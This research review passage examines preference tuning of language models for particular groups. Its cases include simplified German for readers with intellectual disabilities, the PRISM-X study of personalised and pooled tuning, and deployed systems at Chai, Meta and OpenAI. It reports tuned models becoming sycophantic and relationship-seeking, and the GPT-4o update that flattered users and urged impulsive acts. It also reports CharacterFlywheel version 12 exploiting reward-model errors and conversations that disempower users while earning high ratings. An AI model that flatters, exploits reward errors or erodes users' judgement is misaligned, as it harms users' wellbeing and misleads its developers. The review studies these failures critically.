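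The readers never judged texts from the experts' models, so we don't know whether they would have liked them better. The closest evidence is that the experts' models predicted the choices of the four most consistent readers at about chance. This could mean that experts are poor stand-ins for these readers, as sighted people sometimes are for blind people, but it could also mean that the readers' choices were mostly noise. Models tuned on those four readers' own choices did a little better on a similar test, with accuracies of 51%, 58% and 61%.

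### Why the readers' choices taught the models so little

Readers with stable but different preferences would have chosen consistently when they saw the same pair again. These readers were rarely more consistent than chance, so differences between them can't be the main explanation. Such differences may still exist, but these data are too noisy to reveal them.

Part of the inconsistency comes from readers favouring the right-hand text. They chose the left-hand text 36.65% of the time, although the order was random and the figure should have been close to 50%. *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability*, a 2024 review, reports that a tendency to pick the last option is common among people with intellectual disabilities. The texts swap sides in about half of the repeated comparisons, so someone who always chooses the right-hand text will agree with their earlier choice only about half the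 time.

A side bias of this size would not, on its own, bring kappa close to zero. If 27% of choices went to the right-hand text automatically and the readers made all the others consistently, about 36.65% of choices would go to the left, as they did, but kappa would be about 0.54 instead of 0.07. Individual readers may have stronger habits than the overall figure shows, though, because those who favour the left cancel out those who favour the right. Gao and colleagues left three readers out of the training data, one of whom had chosen the same side almost every time. They could measure the habit directly by looking only at repeats on which the texts swapped sides. A reader with a side habit would choose the same side again, while one who was judging the texts would switch.

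Another possibility is that the two texts were too alike. The readers sometimes had trouble choosing because the texts were similar or both suited them. The experts were far more consistent on the same pairs, so most pairs must have differed in some way an expert could see. But a difference that matters to an expert, such as a broken rule of simplified German, may not affect how well someone understands the text.

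The comparison may also have been too demanding, because a reader has to remember how difficult the first text was while reading the second. According to *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* (2023), people are more likely to give biased answers to cognitively demanding questions. Gao and colleagues also mention that annotators may have admitted they struggled to understand the task.

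The study can't show whether the texts were too similar or the task was too difficult, because it included no pairs with a known answer. The researchers could have added some pairs that matched a difficult news sentence with its professional simplification. If readers had picked the simplification 90% of the time, that would have shown that they understood the task and that the ordinary pairs were probably too similar. An even split would have suggested that the task was too difficult.

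Too little data can't be the whole explanation either, because the experts' models learned from the same number of pairs, about 2,400. But the readers' choices were noisier, so more of them were needed to provide the same information. By a rough calculation from the average kappa scores, the readers would have needed to make about eight times as many choices as the experts, or 20,000. At 60 pairs an hour, their speed in the final test, this would take more than 330 hours. The wages would be modest at the study's rate of €10 an hour, but each of the 15 readers would have to spend 22 hours comparing similar sentences.

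Gao and colleagues suggest that DPO may be poorly suited to such choices because it has no explicit reward model. That is possible, since separate reward models did better in Shi and colleagues' experiments when preference pairs were scarce. But a reward model would have learned from the same choices and faced the same limit on how well it could predict them. DPO did learn something from the experts' choices, so label quality probably mattered more here than the method.

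### Judging one text at a time

Gao and colleagues propose a method that needs no comparisons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed how to tune a model on single answers that people have labelled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO assigns each labelled answer a value and adjusts the model to make the values as high as possible:

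value of an answer labelled good = σ(β × (r − z))

value of an answer labelled bad = σ(β × (z − r))

Here β × r is the answer's implicit reward, as in DPO, and the reference point z estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. If training raises r for good answers crudely, z rises too and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

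KTO is also less sensitive than DPO to wrong labels. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly, some of which may be mislabelled. In KTO, the equivalent weight falls from 0.25 for an answer at the reference point to 0.05 for an answer labelled good that the model places three points below it. This reduces the effect of mislabelled answers, but it may also keep the model from learning correct labels that are difficult.

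Ethayarajh and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a public preference dataset. The model's answers beat the dataset's own example answers 60.0% of the time after DPO and 65.2% after KTO. With one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%, KTO reached 63.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so KTO's lead is uncertain. But KTO did at least as well as DPO without using any comparisons between answers.

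Gao and colleagues suggest, as future work, splitting their existing pairs into single labels for KTO. This would keep any noise in the choices and label every rejected text as bad, even when the reader found both texts easy. Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs the same way in their own experiments and call the assumption naive.

Collecting new labels for single texts instead of pairs would halve the reading and remove the need to compare. But people with intellectual disabilities often say yes to yes-or-no questions whatever the question, according to *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability*. A reader who called every text easy would give the model nothing to learn from. The strength of this bias may depend on the interviewer. *Questioning the answer*, a 2010 study of conversations with young people with intellectual disabilities, describes research that attributes such answers as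 much to how people ask questions as to the person answering. It would therefore make sense to try several wordings on a few readers, with some repeated texts, before collecting thousands of labels.

KTO is also a poor fit for a group with real disagreements. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about which of two answers is better, the best model under KTO's default settings produces only the answer the majority prefers. This is useful if the minority's labels are mistakes, but not if some readers need a different kind of text.

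A later paper, *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025), uses four language models to write the candidate texts and also uses language models, instead of people, to judge them. Its tuning method was designed to avoid penalising a rejected text too heavily when it is only slightly worse than the chosen one. This could help with pairs of similar texts, but without readers' own judgements it can't correct mistakes about what they find easy.

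### Preferring a text and understanding it

Even perfectly consistent choices would show only which text readers believe they understand better. In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) measured understanding directly in 18 adults with intellectual disabilities in Austria and 18 adults without. Everyone read 12 German texts in a tablet app, each in its original, professionally simplified or automatically simplified version. They rated each text's difficulty on a five-point scale and answered four multiple-choice questions about it. The app recorded their reading speed and response times.

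The readers with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.8% for the others. Trained experts wrote the professional simplifications, following guidelines checked with target readers, so a good measure should show that these versions are easier than the originals. For the readers with intellectual disabilities, the questions showed this best and the difficulty ratings showed it worst. These readers also tended to rate the automatic simplifications as easier than the originals, but their answers showed only a modest benefit.

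This study tested ratings rather than choices between two texts, and its simplification model was older and weaker than the ones Gao and colleagues tuned. It still gives good reason to doubt readers' reports that they understand one text better than another. Some readers skimmed or skipped texts on the first reading, at speeds of up to thousands of words a minute, and still rated them. Many readers with intellectual disabilities would probably also struggle to compare two texts from memory. In a test of short-term memory, their median was 4.5 digits, compared with 7 in the other group.

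A text can also seem easier because something is missing. Säuberli and colleagues had to drop 9 of their 48 questions for the automatic versions because those versions no longer contained the answers. The readers in the German preference study couldn't see the original sentence, so they couldn't notice what was missing. The people who made the pairs tried to prevent such losses by choosing faithful versions, but no such check applies when the tuned model writes new texts for the public.

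*An Investigation Of The Impact Of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Redmon, 2026) compared preference with comprehension among school students with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The students read grade-level science and social studies passages and AI-adapted versions, then wrote down what they remembered. Most preferred the adapted versions, which significantly improved comprehension for the 11 stronger readers but had no significant effect for the five weakest. Five students are too few to rule out a benefit, but a developer who had asked only about preference would have had no reason to check whether the adapted versions helped the weakest readers.

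Researchers could instead build preference pairs from comprehension tests, treating the version that leads to more correct answers as the preferred one. Each version would need its own readers, because answering the questions once would affect a reader's second attempt. That makes every pair expensive, so this approach may suit testing a tuned model better than training one.

### Consistent labels from an automatic scorer

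DPO can adjust text difficulty very effectively when the labels are consistent. Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to simplify Russian for foreign learners at three levels of a European scale, from A1 (beginner) through A2 to B1 (intermediate). The model wrote up to seven versions of each text, and an automatic scorer chose the preferred and rejected ones according to the target level. The scorer was trained on another automatic tool's ratings and differed from them by half a level on average.

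The scorer placed 52% of the original model's texts at the target level, and 87% of the best DPO-tuned model's. The choice of rejected texts had a large effect on accuracy. One version of the B1 training data always labelled the hardest candidate as preferred and the easiest as rejected. On science texts, this reduced B1 accuracy from 74% to 10%, because the model learned to write texts that were too hard. When the rejected texts included some that were too hard, accuracy was 59%.

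Mustakova and Sorokin used the same scorer to pick the training pairs and grade the results, so they also had people check 60 texts. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics rated how natural the texts were and how well they kept the meaning. One annotator judged whether the grammar suited the level and found that it did in 45 of the 60. No learners of Russian took part.

The scorer and the human judges differed most at A1. The scorer put all of the best model's A1 texts at the right level, but the human judges gave them only 3.1 to 3.3 out of 5 for fluency and 3.5 for keeping the meaning, well below the other levels. One original said that land in the city was expensive, but the A1 version said that the city was expensive, so a beginner could understand the sentence and still be misinformed.

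## Experiments that test tuned models on real and simulated users

Researchers have mostly tested personalised tuning on simulated users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people whose preferences had been used to train the models and asked them to judge the results. The participants preferred a personalised model to a generically tuned one, but barely preferred it to a model tuned on everyone's pooled choices. Simulated users ranked the models in much the same order, but poorly predicted which one a particular person would like.

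### A learned vector for each user

The personalised model used P-DPO, a method from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). A language model converts every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. P-DPO puts a few extra vectors in front of the prompt, ten of them in PRISM-X. They work like invented words that describe the user, and training finds the numbers that best explain the user's choices.

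One person's choices are too few to determine ten long vectors from scratch. Users therefore share a bank of K components, V₁ to V_K, and each user has K weights of their own:

user's vectors = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

The components are roughly like common types of taste, and the weights set how much of each type a person has. Training adjusts the components, the weights and the language model together, using this loss:

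loss = −α log σ(margin with the user's vectors) − (1 − α) log σ(margin with generic vectors)

The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, as in ordinary DPO. The generic vectors are shared and capture what users have in common. The setting α, between 0 and 1, balances the two goals. Someone who supplied no preferences gets the generic vectors, so P-DPO can't adapt to a new user's choices without more training.

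Li and colleagues first tested P-DPO on simulated preferences for ten annotators of Reddit summaries. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The tuned model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. No summary is shorter than an empty one, so P-DPO had separated the two preferences perfectly. A real person who likes brevity would have rejected an empty summary, but the simulated users judged only length.

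In a more realistic test, GPT-4o played 20 participants from PRISM, the dataset of real people's ratings that several audits of reward models used. When both methods had a written description of each user, the P-DPO models won or tied 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons with ordinary DPO. A P-DPO version with only the learned vectors, which is closer to the one in PRISM-X, reached 51% with the same 20 users and 65% with a larger set of 70.

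### What 530 returning participants preferred

PRISM's 1,500 participants had given about 46 ratings each in late 2023, after writing a statement of how they wanted AI to behave. Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with P-DPO and, separately, with ordinary DPO on the pooled data. They compared the two tuned models with the original Llama model, which had gone through only Meta's generic preference tuning. The fourth model in the comparison was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters whose prompt included information about the participant. For some participants the prompt gave basic demographics, and for others it also included GPT-4o's summary of their PRISM preferences.

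The 530 people who returned in September 2025 came from 52 countries. Each held four rounds of conversation without knowing which model was which. One round was on any subject, one on something important to them, one on a controversial issue and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of four models and picked the best. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They also said how much they would pay, up to $10, for a hypothetical weekly subscription.

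| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the generic model | Weekly payment compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| DPO on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic Llama | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both DPO-tuned models clearly did better than the generic one, by about as much in conversations about emotional wellbeing as in the others. The rankings imply that a participant would prefer P-DPO over the generic model 59% of the time and pooled DPO over it 58% of the time.

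The difference between personal and pooled tuning was much smaller. Participants rated P-DPO 1.46 points higher than pooled DPO, a statistically significant difference, but did not rank it first significantly more often. According to the full rankings, a participant would prefer P-DPO to pooled DPO 51% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 53%. The 1.46-point gap may itself be too high, because technical errors affected 6.7% of all conversations and affected the pooled model most. The main analysis adjusts for this, but when Kirk and colleagues removed the affected conversations instead, the gap fell to 0.9 points. It fell to 0.7 when they removed every round with an error, and to 0.4 when they removed every participant who had seen one.

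Pooled tuning therefore produced at least three-quarters of P-DPO's gain in ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the participants may have mostly wanted the same things, or that their questions may have revealed enough about them for ordinary DPO to adapt its answers. Forty-six ratings, spread over unrelated subjects, may also be too few to show how one person's taste differs from other people's.

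The pooled model may have outperformed the generic one because tuning on the participants' own preferences suits them better than tuning on other people's, or simply because it had extra training. The experiment does not separate these explanations, because it included no model with the same amount of extra training on strangers' choices.

Personalised prompting did worse than no personalisation, and participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version about six points lower than the 8-billion one. Kirk and colleagues used fairly small open models and did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, adding demographic details made most reward models match groups less well, so the content of the prompts may matter too.

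### Longer and more flattering answers

The tuned models also wrote longer first replies, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for personalised prompting. Every extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being the participant's first choice by 1.57. At that rate, being 49 characters longer than the generic model's replies would raise the tuned replies' odds by about 25%, regardless of content. The table shows each tuned model's advantage over the generic one before and after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. Odds of 1 mean no advantage.

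| Measure | P-DPO | P-DPO, adjusted | Pooled DPO | Pooled DPO, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of first choice | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Odds of top rank after the conversation | 1.70 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Rating | +5.78 | +3.26 | +4.33 | +2.54 |

Length accounts for nearly all of pooled DPO's advantage in first choices and a little over 40% of each model's advantage in ratings. It also accounts for about half the gap between the two, which shrinks from 1.46 to 0.72 points.

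Adjusting for length may not make the comparison fairer. A first reply of 306 characters is only about 50 words, so an extra phrase could easily add something useful, and the adjustment would then remove a real benefit. In longer conversations, people may also have drawn more text out of the models they already liked. But some people mistake length for quality, and the experiment can't separate that bias from a real benefit.

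Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 for several traits. The tuned models scored higher than the two untuned competitors for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50, for relationship-seeking (such as claiming to share the user's experiences) by 0.63, and for giving specific rather than generic answers by 0.46.

People gave higher ratings to responses that showed more of any of the three traits, even after an adjustment for length. Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the changes from tuning gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These estimates are only approximate because they are based on correlations, but they suggest that useful detail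 contributed more to the ratings than flattery did.

The increase in flattery is still a concern, because people may enjoy it in a short test but be worse off after months of it, and PRISM-X did not follow anyone for that long. The result also shows that dropping the reward model doesn't prevent flattery from increasing, since both tuned models learned directly from preference pairs. If people favour flattering answers in those pairs, DPO makes such answers more likely.

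### The same experiment with simulated users

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographic details, their description of their values and their statement of how AI should behave. In one version, it read the person's four conversations and then ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same broad theme before ranking the models.

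The models' overall strengths in the simulated rankings correlated closely with their strengths in the human rankings, at 0.99 for the version given the human conversations and 0.98 for the other. However, the comparison covers only four models, two of them clearly stronger than the rest, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The version with the higher correlation also ranked pooled DPO above P-DPO, the reverse of the human result, so it would have misled a researcher testing whether personal tuning beats pooled tuning.

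Predictions for individuals were much weaker. The table covers 1,855 rounds from 497 people. The last column shows the approximate share of model pairs ranked in the right order, converted from Kirk and colleagues' rank correlations.

| Source of the prediction | Favourite model identified | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
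| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings in the same round | 68.8% | 79% |

The last row shows self-consistency, meaning whether the model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first. GPT-4o scored far below this ceiling, which is generous because people rated the models straight after ranking them and might agree with themselves less on another day.

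Always guessing P-DPO would identify the favourite about 31% of the time, based on its chance of coming first in the human rankings. GPT-4o did scarcely better after holding its own conversations, despite having a profile of each person. Reading people's actual conversations gave it some information about individuals, but that requires each person to have held the conversations already.

Simulated users can reproduce a group's overall preferences while predicting individuals poorly, because individual errors cancel out in the average. Suppose simulated users ignored their profiles and picked favourites at random, with the same probabilities as the human population: 31%, 30%, 22% and 17%. Their overall preferences would match the population's, but each simulated user would match the real person only 26% of the time.

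The order in which GPT-4o saw the models was a large source of error. After its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position 7% of the time, while people chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so the bias did not favour any model overall, but it still made individual predictions less accurate. In a study with a fixed order, the bias could determine which method wins.

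GPT-4o's simulated conversations also differed from the participants'. It often brought up standard policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while real users also asked about abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users differed less from one another than real users did, especially when talking about emotional wellbeing. The simulated messages were polished and tended to repeat details from the profile. They averaged 2.3 on the 10-point scale for natural writing, compared with 7.3 for real users' messages.

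These differences changed how the tested models behaved. A model's next reply tended to become more sycophantic when a real user became more agreeable, but less sycophantic when a simulated user did. A long simulated conversation could therefore miss the escalating mutual flattery that would develop with a real person. The simulated judges would not have corrected this either, because they rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did.

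Researchers have validated most methods for training a model to fit a group only on simulated users. Results from simulated users alone justify some confidence in large average differences between models, but much less in small differences or in any claim that a model suits a particular person. Simulated users from a small community may be even less reliable if the simulator was trained on little text by that community's members and relies on stereotypes instead.

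Simulators may improve. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4o with a written profile was a common but basic method. *HumanLM* (2026) describes a simulator trained specifically for the task. In one test, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with replies from three simulators. Participants judged HumanLM's reply the most similar 41.4% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. That shows progress in imitating what people write, but predicting which of two answers they would prefer is a different task.

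Researchers can check a simulator by running a smaller study with real people alongside it. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) uses this design for a system that infers writing preferences from users' edits to its summaries.

### A few preferences in the prompt

Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), Singh and colleagues' method for inferring what a new user wants, gives the model a prompt containing a few pairs of answers with the user's choices, followed by a new question. Most of the tests used four or eight pairs. At each training step, the researchers pick a user, put some of that user's choices in the prompt and compute the loss on another pair that the same user judged. Because users disagree, the model has to use the examples to predict which answer this user prefers.

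Training can use the DPO loss or a similar one, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which pushes the gap between the two answers towards a fixed target instead of always rewarding a larger gap. The model can also first write a description of the user from the examples and then use it to answer the question.

Singh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic data because they knew of no suitable large public dataset of real people's choices. For the task they later tried on real people, they used language models to invent 1,500 users, write questions and answers, and choose between the answers as each user would. The questions were about everyday matters, such as which podcast to listen to or what to do at the weekend.

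Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, took part in the human study. Each person made choices on nine questions, which supplied the examples for the prompt, and then compared two answers to each of 11 new questions, one from FSPO and one from a model that did not adapt to the user. People preferred FSPO's answer to the original Llama model's 68.2% of the time, and to the answer from a version with supervised fine-tuning on the synthetic data 72.3% of the time. The headline figure of 70% is the average of the two.

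The 87% figure for synthetic users also covers film reviews and explanations for different levels of education. On everyday advice alone, FSPO beat the original model 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% with the extra description step. These are the fairest figures to compare with the 68.2% among real people, which is at least 14 points lower.

Some drop was likely, because the synthetic users were unusually consistent. A simple profile might not cover food, so the simulated user could prefer a vegan recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. In such cases, the researchers had a model pick an answer at random and add a matching taste to the profile. The typical uncertainty about a choice fell from the equivalent of a 66/34 split to about 97/3. They also discarded pairs where swapping the order of the answers changed the choice. Real people are less consistent, and the German readers, who often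 reversed their own choices, are an extreme example.

Still, the human result is encouraging. The researchers kept both answers to about 250 words, with the same format and number of viewpoints, so length can't explain much of FSPO's lead, whereas it can in PRISM-X. The questions were also new, so FSPO was not just repeating answers the person had already approved.

The human study did not include a model tuned on pooled preferences, though, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from personalisation. With synthetic users, ordinary IPO on the pooled choices beat the original model 72.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for FSPO. IPO therefore achieved about two-thirds of FSPO's gain over an even split. If the same held for real people, most of the gain would come from general tuning, as it did in PRISM-X.

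FSPO predicted stored choices in PRISM with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. The choices came from real people, but the test covers only answers that already existed. P-DPO and pooled DPO differed only slightly with returning participants, which is a reason to check whether an advantage like FSPO's carries over to new answers. Singh and colleagues didn't check this with PRISM, and they call their human study preliminary.

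### What participants thought of personalisation

A model tuned on old preferences is useful only if people still hold them. Kirk and colleagues showed the returning participants what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. This was despite a rise from 5% to 32% in the share who used language models every day. Almost half edited their statement when invited to, though most of the changes were small. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%.

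People may tend to agree with their own earlier words, and a general statement such as "be honest and concise" can stay the same while particular choices change. Participants did not judge their original pairs of answers again. But the models tuned on two-year-old ratings did well, which is some evidence that the preferences that mattered had lasted.

Participants also rated six ways of personalising an assistant for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. On a scale from 0 to 100, writing instructions in their own words averaged 76 and rating the assistant's answers averaged 73. The four methods that infer what people want without asking them scored lower, averaging 52.5 compared with 74.2 for the two that ask. Using the full chat history scored 64, demographic information 61, psychological characteristics 50 and physical reactions such as facial expressions 36.

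Survey participants rated chat history as fairly useful but marked it down more on control and comfort. A blind user might be happy to tell an assistant about their sight but object if it inferred this from old messages, although this is a guess because the survey did not ask about disability. DPO, P-DPO and FSPO can all learn from choices people make deliberately, which fits what participants found acceptable.

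Participants found writing instructions for an assistant the most acceptable method, but the prompts based on their profiles produced the least popular answers in the experiment. Those prompts also contained demographic details, and some left out the participant's own statement, so the result doesn't show that people's instructions are useless.

### Where a specialised group could differ

PRISM-X is much larger than any of the studies with blind users or readers with intellectual disabilities, but its participants shared no particular need. About two in five were born in the United Kingdom or the United States, and three in five were native English speakers. Participants also chose what to talk about, which gave the pooled model clues about them that it would lack in the street example.

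The average could also hide a large benefit to a few people. Suppose 5% of participants had unusual needs and preferred P-DPO to pooled DPO 90% of the time, while everyone else was evenly split. The overall preference for P-DPO would be 52%, well within the experiment's margin of error. The small gain from personal tuning is therefore good evidence that most people in a broad population don't need their own version of a model, but weak evidence about a small community with a strong shared need.

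For such a community, tuning one model on the choices of all its members may work better than either method in the experiment. It would avoid averaging their preferences with everyone else's, and members would not each have to supply enough choices to train a personal vector. Neither PRISM-X nor the FSPO human study tested this approach.

PRISM-X also had no arm in which a reward model guided the tuning. Both of its tuned models were trained on the participants' own ratings, using DPO or a variant of it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reward model trained on the same ratings would have done better or worse, or whether these people would have liked the answers less if a generic reward model had guided the tuning.

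## Evidence from systems in use

Several companies and one university course have tuned models on a particular group's feedback and then deployed them to that group. In randomised tests, people mostly did more of what the developers had rewarded, such as clicking on adverts or returning to a chatbot. Few of the tests measured whether people were better off, and none compared a group's own reward model with a generic one.

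### Comments on students' work

Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, tuned a model for the staff of a university probability course. They ran it in two terms, one with 330 students and 15 teaching assistants and the other with 289 students and 13 assistants. For each student's answer, a teaching assistant saw two AI-written comments, one from GPT-4o and one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The assistant could pick one, edit it or write a new comment.

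Between assignments, the researchers retrained the Llama model on these choices using DPO. When an assistant picked one of the two AI comments, that comment became the preferred answer and the other the rejected one. When the assistant edited a comment or wrote a new one, the researchers treated that text as better than both AI versions, which gave two preference pairs. Each assignment produced about 1,400 pairs on average, and each round of training took seven hours on three graphics cards.

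The table shows whose comments the assistants used. It leaves out the fourth assignment, when a software bug hid equations from the models.

| Assignment | Assistant's own | Llama | GPT-4o | Llama's share of AI comments used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before DPO) | 71.2% | 12.5% | 16.3% | 43% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 16.3% | 14.8% | 52% |
| 5 | 58.7% | 27.5% | 13.8% | 67% |

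The Llama model overtook GPT-4o once DPO began, but the assistants still wrote about half or more of the comments themselves. Only one assistant graded each problem, and the problems changed every time, so some of the variation may reflect differences between graders and problems.

A study with ten current or former members of the course staff avoided these difficulties. They compared comments on the same students' answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the DPO-tuned model's comment 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time (p = 0.007), and found neither suitable in the remaining cases. They also rated how insightful the comments were on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.13 for the DPO-tuned model, 2.79 for GPT-4o, and 2.82 for a Llama model with only supervised fine-tuning on past comments. Training on the staff's choices therefore seems to have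 improved the model in ways that training it to imitate their past comments did not.

This is good evidence that the tuning suited teachers, but Woodrow and colleagues did not measure how the students who read the comments responded or whether they learned more.

GPT-4o scored the comments automatically, and the results suggest that students' interests could differ from the staff's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the DPO-tuned model's comments scored 0.99 for positive tone but only 0.16 for suggesting improvements, compared with 0.93 and 0.32 for teachers' own comments. This is weak evidence, because the scoring method was designed only for incorrect answers, and some of the human evaluators praised the tuned model's practical suggestions. Still, a teaching assistant with 300 answers to grade may accept a friendly comment that leaves the student unsure what to change.

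### Rewards from the audience

Other developers have trained models on signals from the people who read the output. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example on Chai, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, friends or mentors. The reward models learned from users' behaviour to predict whether someone would continue the conversation after a reply, or whether they would ask the chatbot to try again.

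The chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app showed the one a reward model scored highest. The reward models were not used to retrain the chatbot. A control group talked to the same chatbot without a reward model, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing replies this way. The table shows the changes relative to the control group over a 30-day test on new users.

| Behaviour the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
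|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the last two are too close to tell apart. But the reward model that lengthened conversations most retained the fewest users. In other tests, conversation length rose by as much as 70%. A developer who looked only at length could easily have chosen the wrong reward model.

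Explicit ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, which left little to learn from. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error.

Meta used clicks as the reward for a tool that rewrites advertisers' text, as described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took old adverts that had run with several wordings but the same picture and target audience, and treated the wording with the higher click rate as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO. From February to April 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate example rewrites.

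The tuned model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% of views to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for this gain. Advertisers with the tuned model also created 18.5% more variations of their text, though no more adverts. Meta's system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain could come from having more variations to choose from.

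The click rate averages over everyone who saw an advert, so it can be high even for wording that confuses a small group. Jiang and colleagues use clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are rarer and harder to measure. Neither clicks nor purchases measure whether the reader was glad to have seen the advert.

### A reward model that favoured English

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model, which learned from trained annotators' preferences, favoured English replies even when the user wrote in Hindi. The chat model often answered Hindi speakers in English or added translations they had not asked for.

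The developers collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model and added examples based on the failures to the chat model's training data. On a difficult test set, language failures fell from 75% to 1.5% and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%. The reward model in a real product had misjudged a group of users, and the developers largely fixed the behaviour without abandoning it. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much the corrected reward model contributed. The fault was also unusually visible, since anyone who checks can spot a reply in the wrong language, while a missing detail in a street description is harder to notice.

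Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12. On users' prompts, the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, more than usual. On prompts from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In live use, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that tuning had exploited the reward model's errors, and they now try to keep this win rate below 65%.

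They also compared GRPO with online DPO in a live test. GRPO led by 1.52% on engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people use the characters. Both methods used the reward model, since online DPO relies on scores for newly written replies. The test therefore provides little evidence about ordinary DPO. Replacing old prompts with recent ones raised breadth by a similar 1.6%, and engagement per active user by 10.6%.

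### When users' approval misleads

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It also acknowledges that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

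OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly wrong, but the automatic evaluations looked good and the users in a small live test liked the model. OpenAI released the update because of those results and later called this the wrong decision.

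The feedback came from the people the model was meant to serve, so unrepresentative annotators can't explain the failure. Users approved of individual replies that were bad for them or for the product over time. In PRISM-X, the Llama models tuned on participants' own preferences also became more sycophantic. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, so its account doesn't show how much of the problem the new reward caused.

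Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery because people often give them at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained on these ratings learns to favour such pleasantries. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a useful clarifying question that came before it. Meta therefore used thumbs-up predictions only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

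Users may also approve of replies that weaken their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined how users rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could disempower them, for example by distorting their beliefs or making decisions for them. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. According to the study, training preference models on such ratings could encourage this behaviour.

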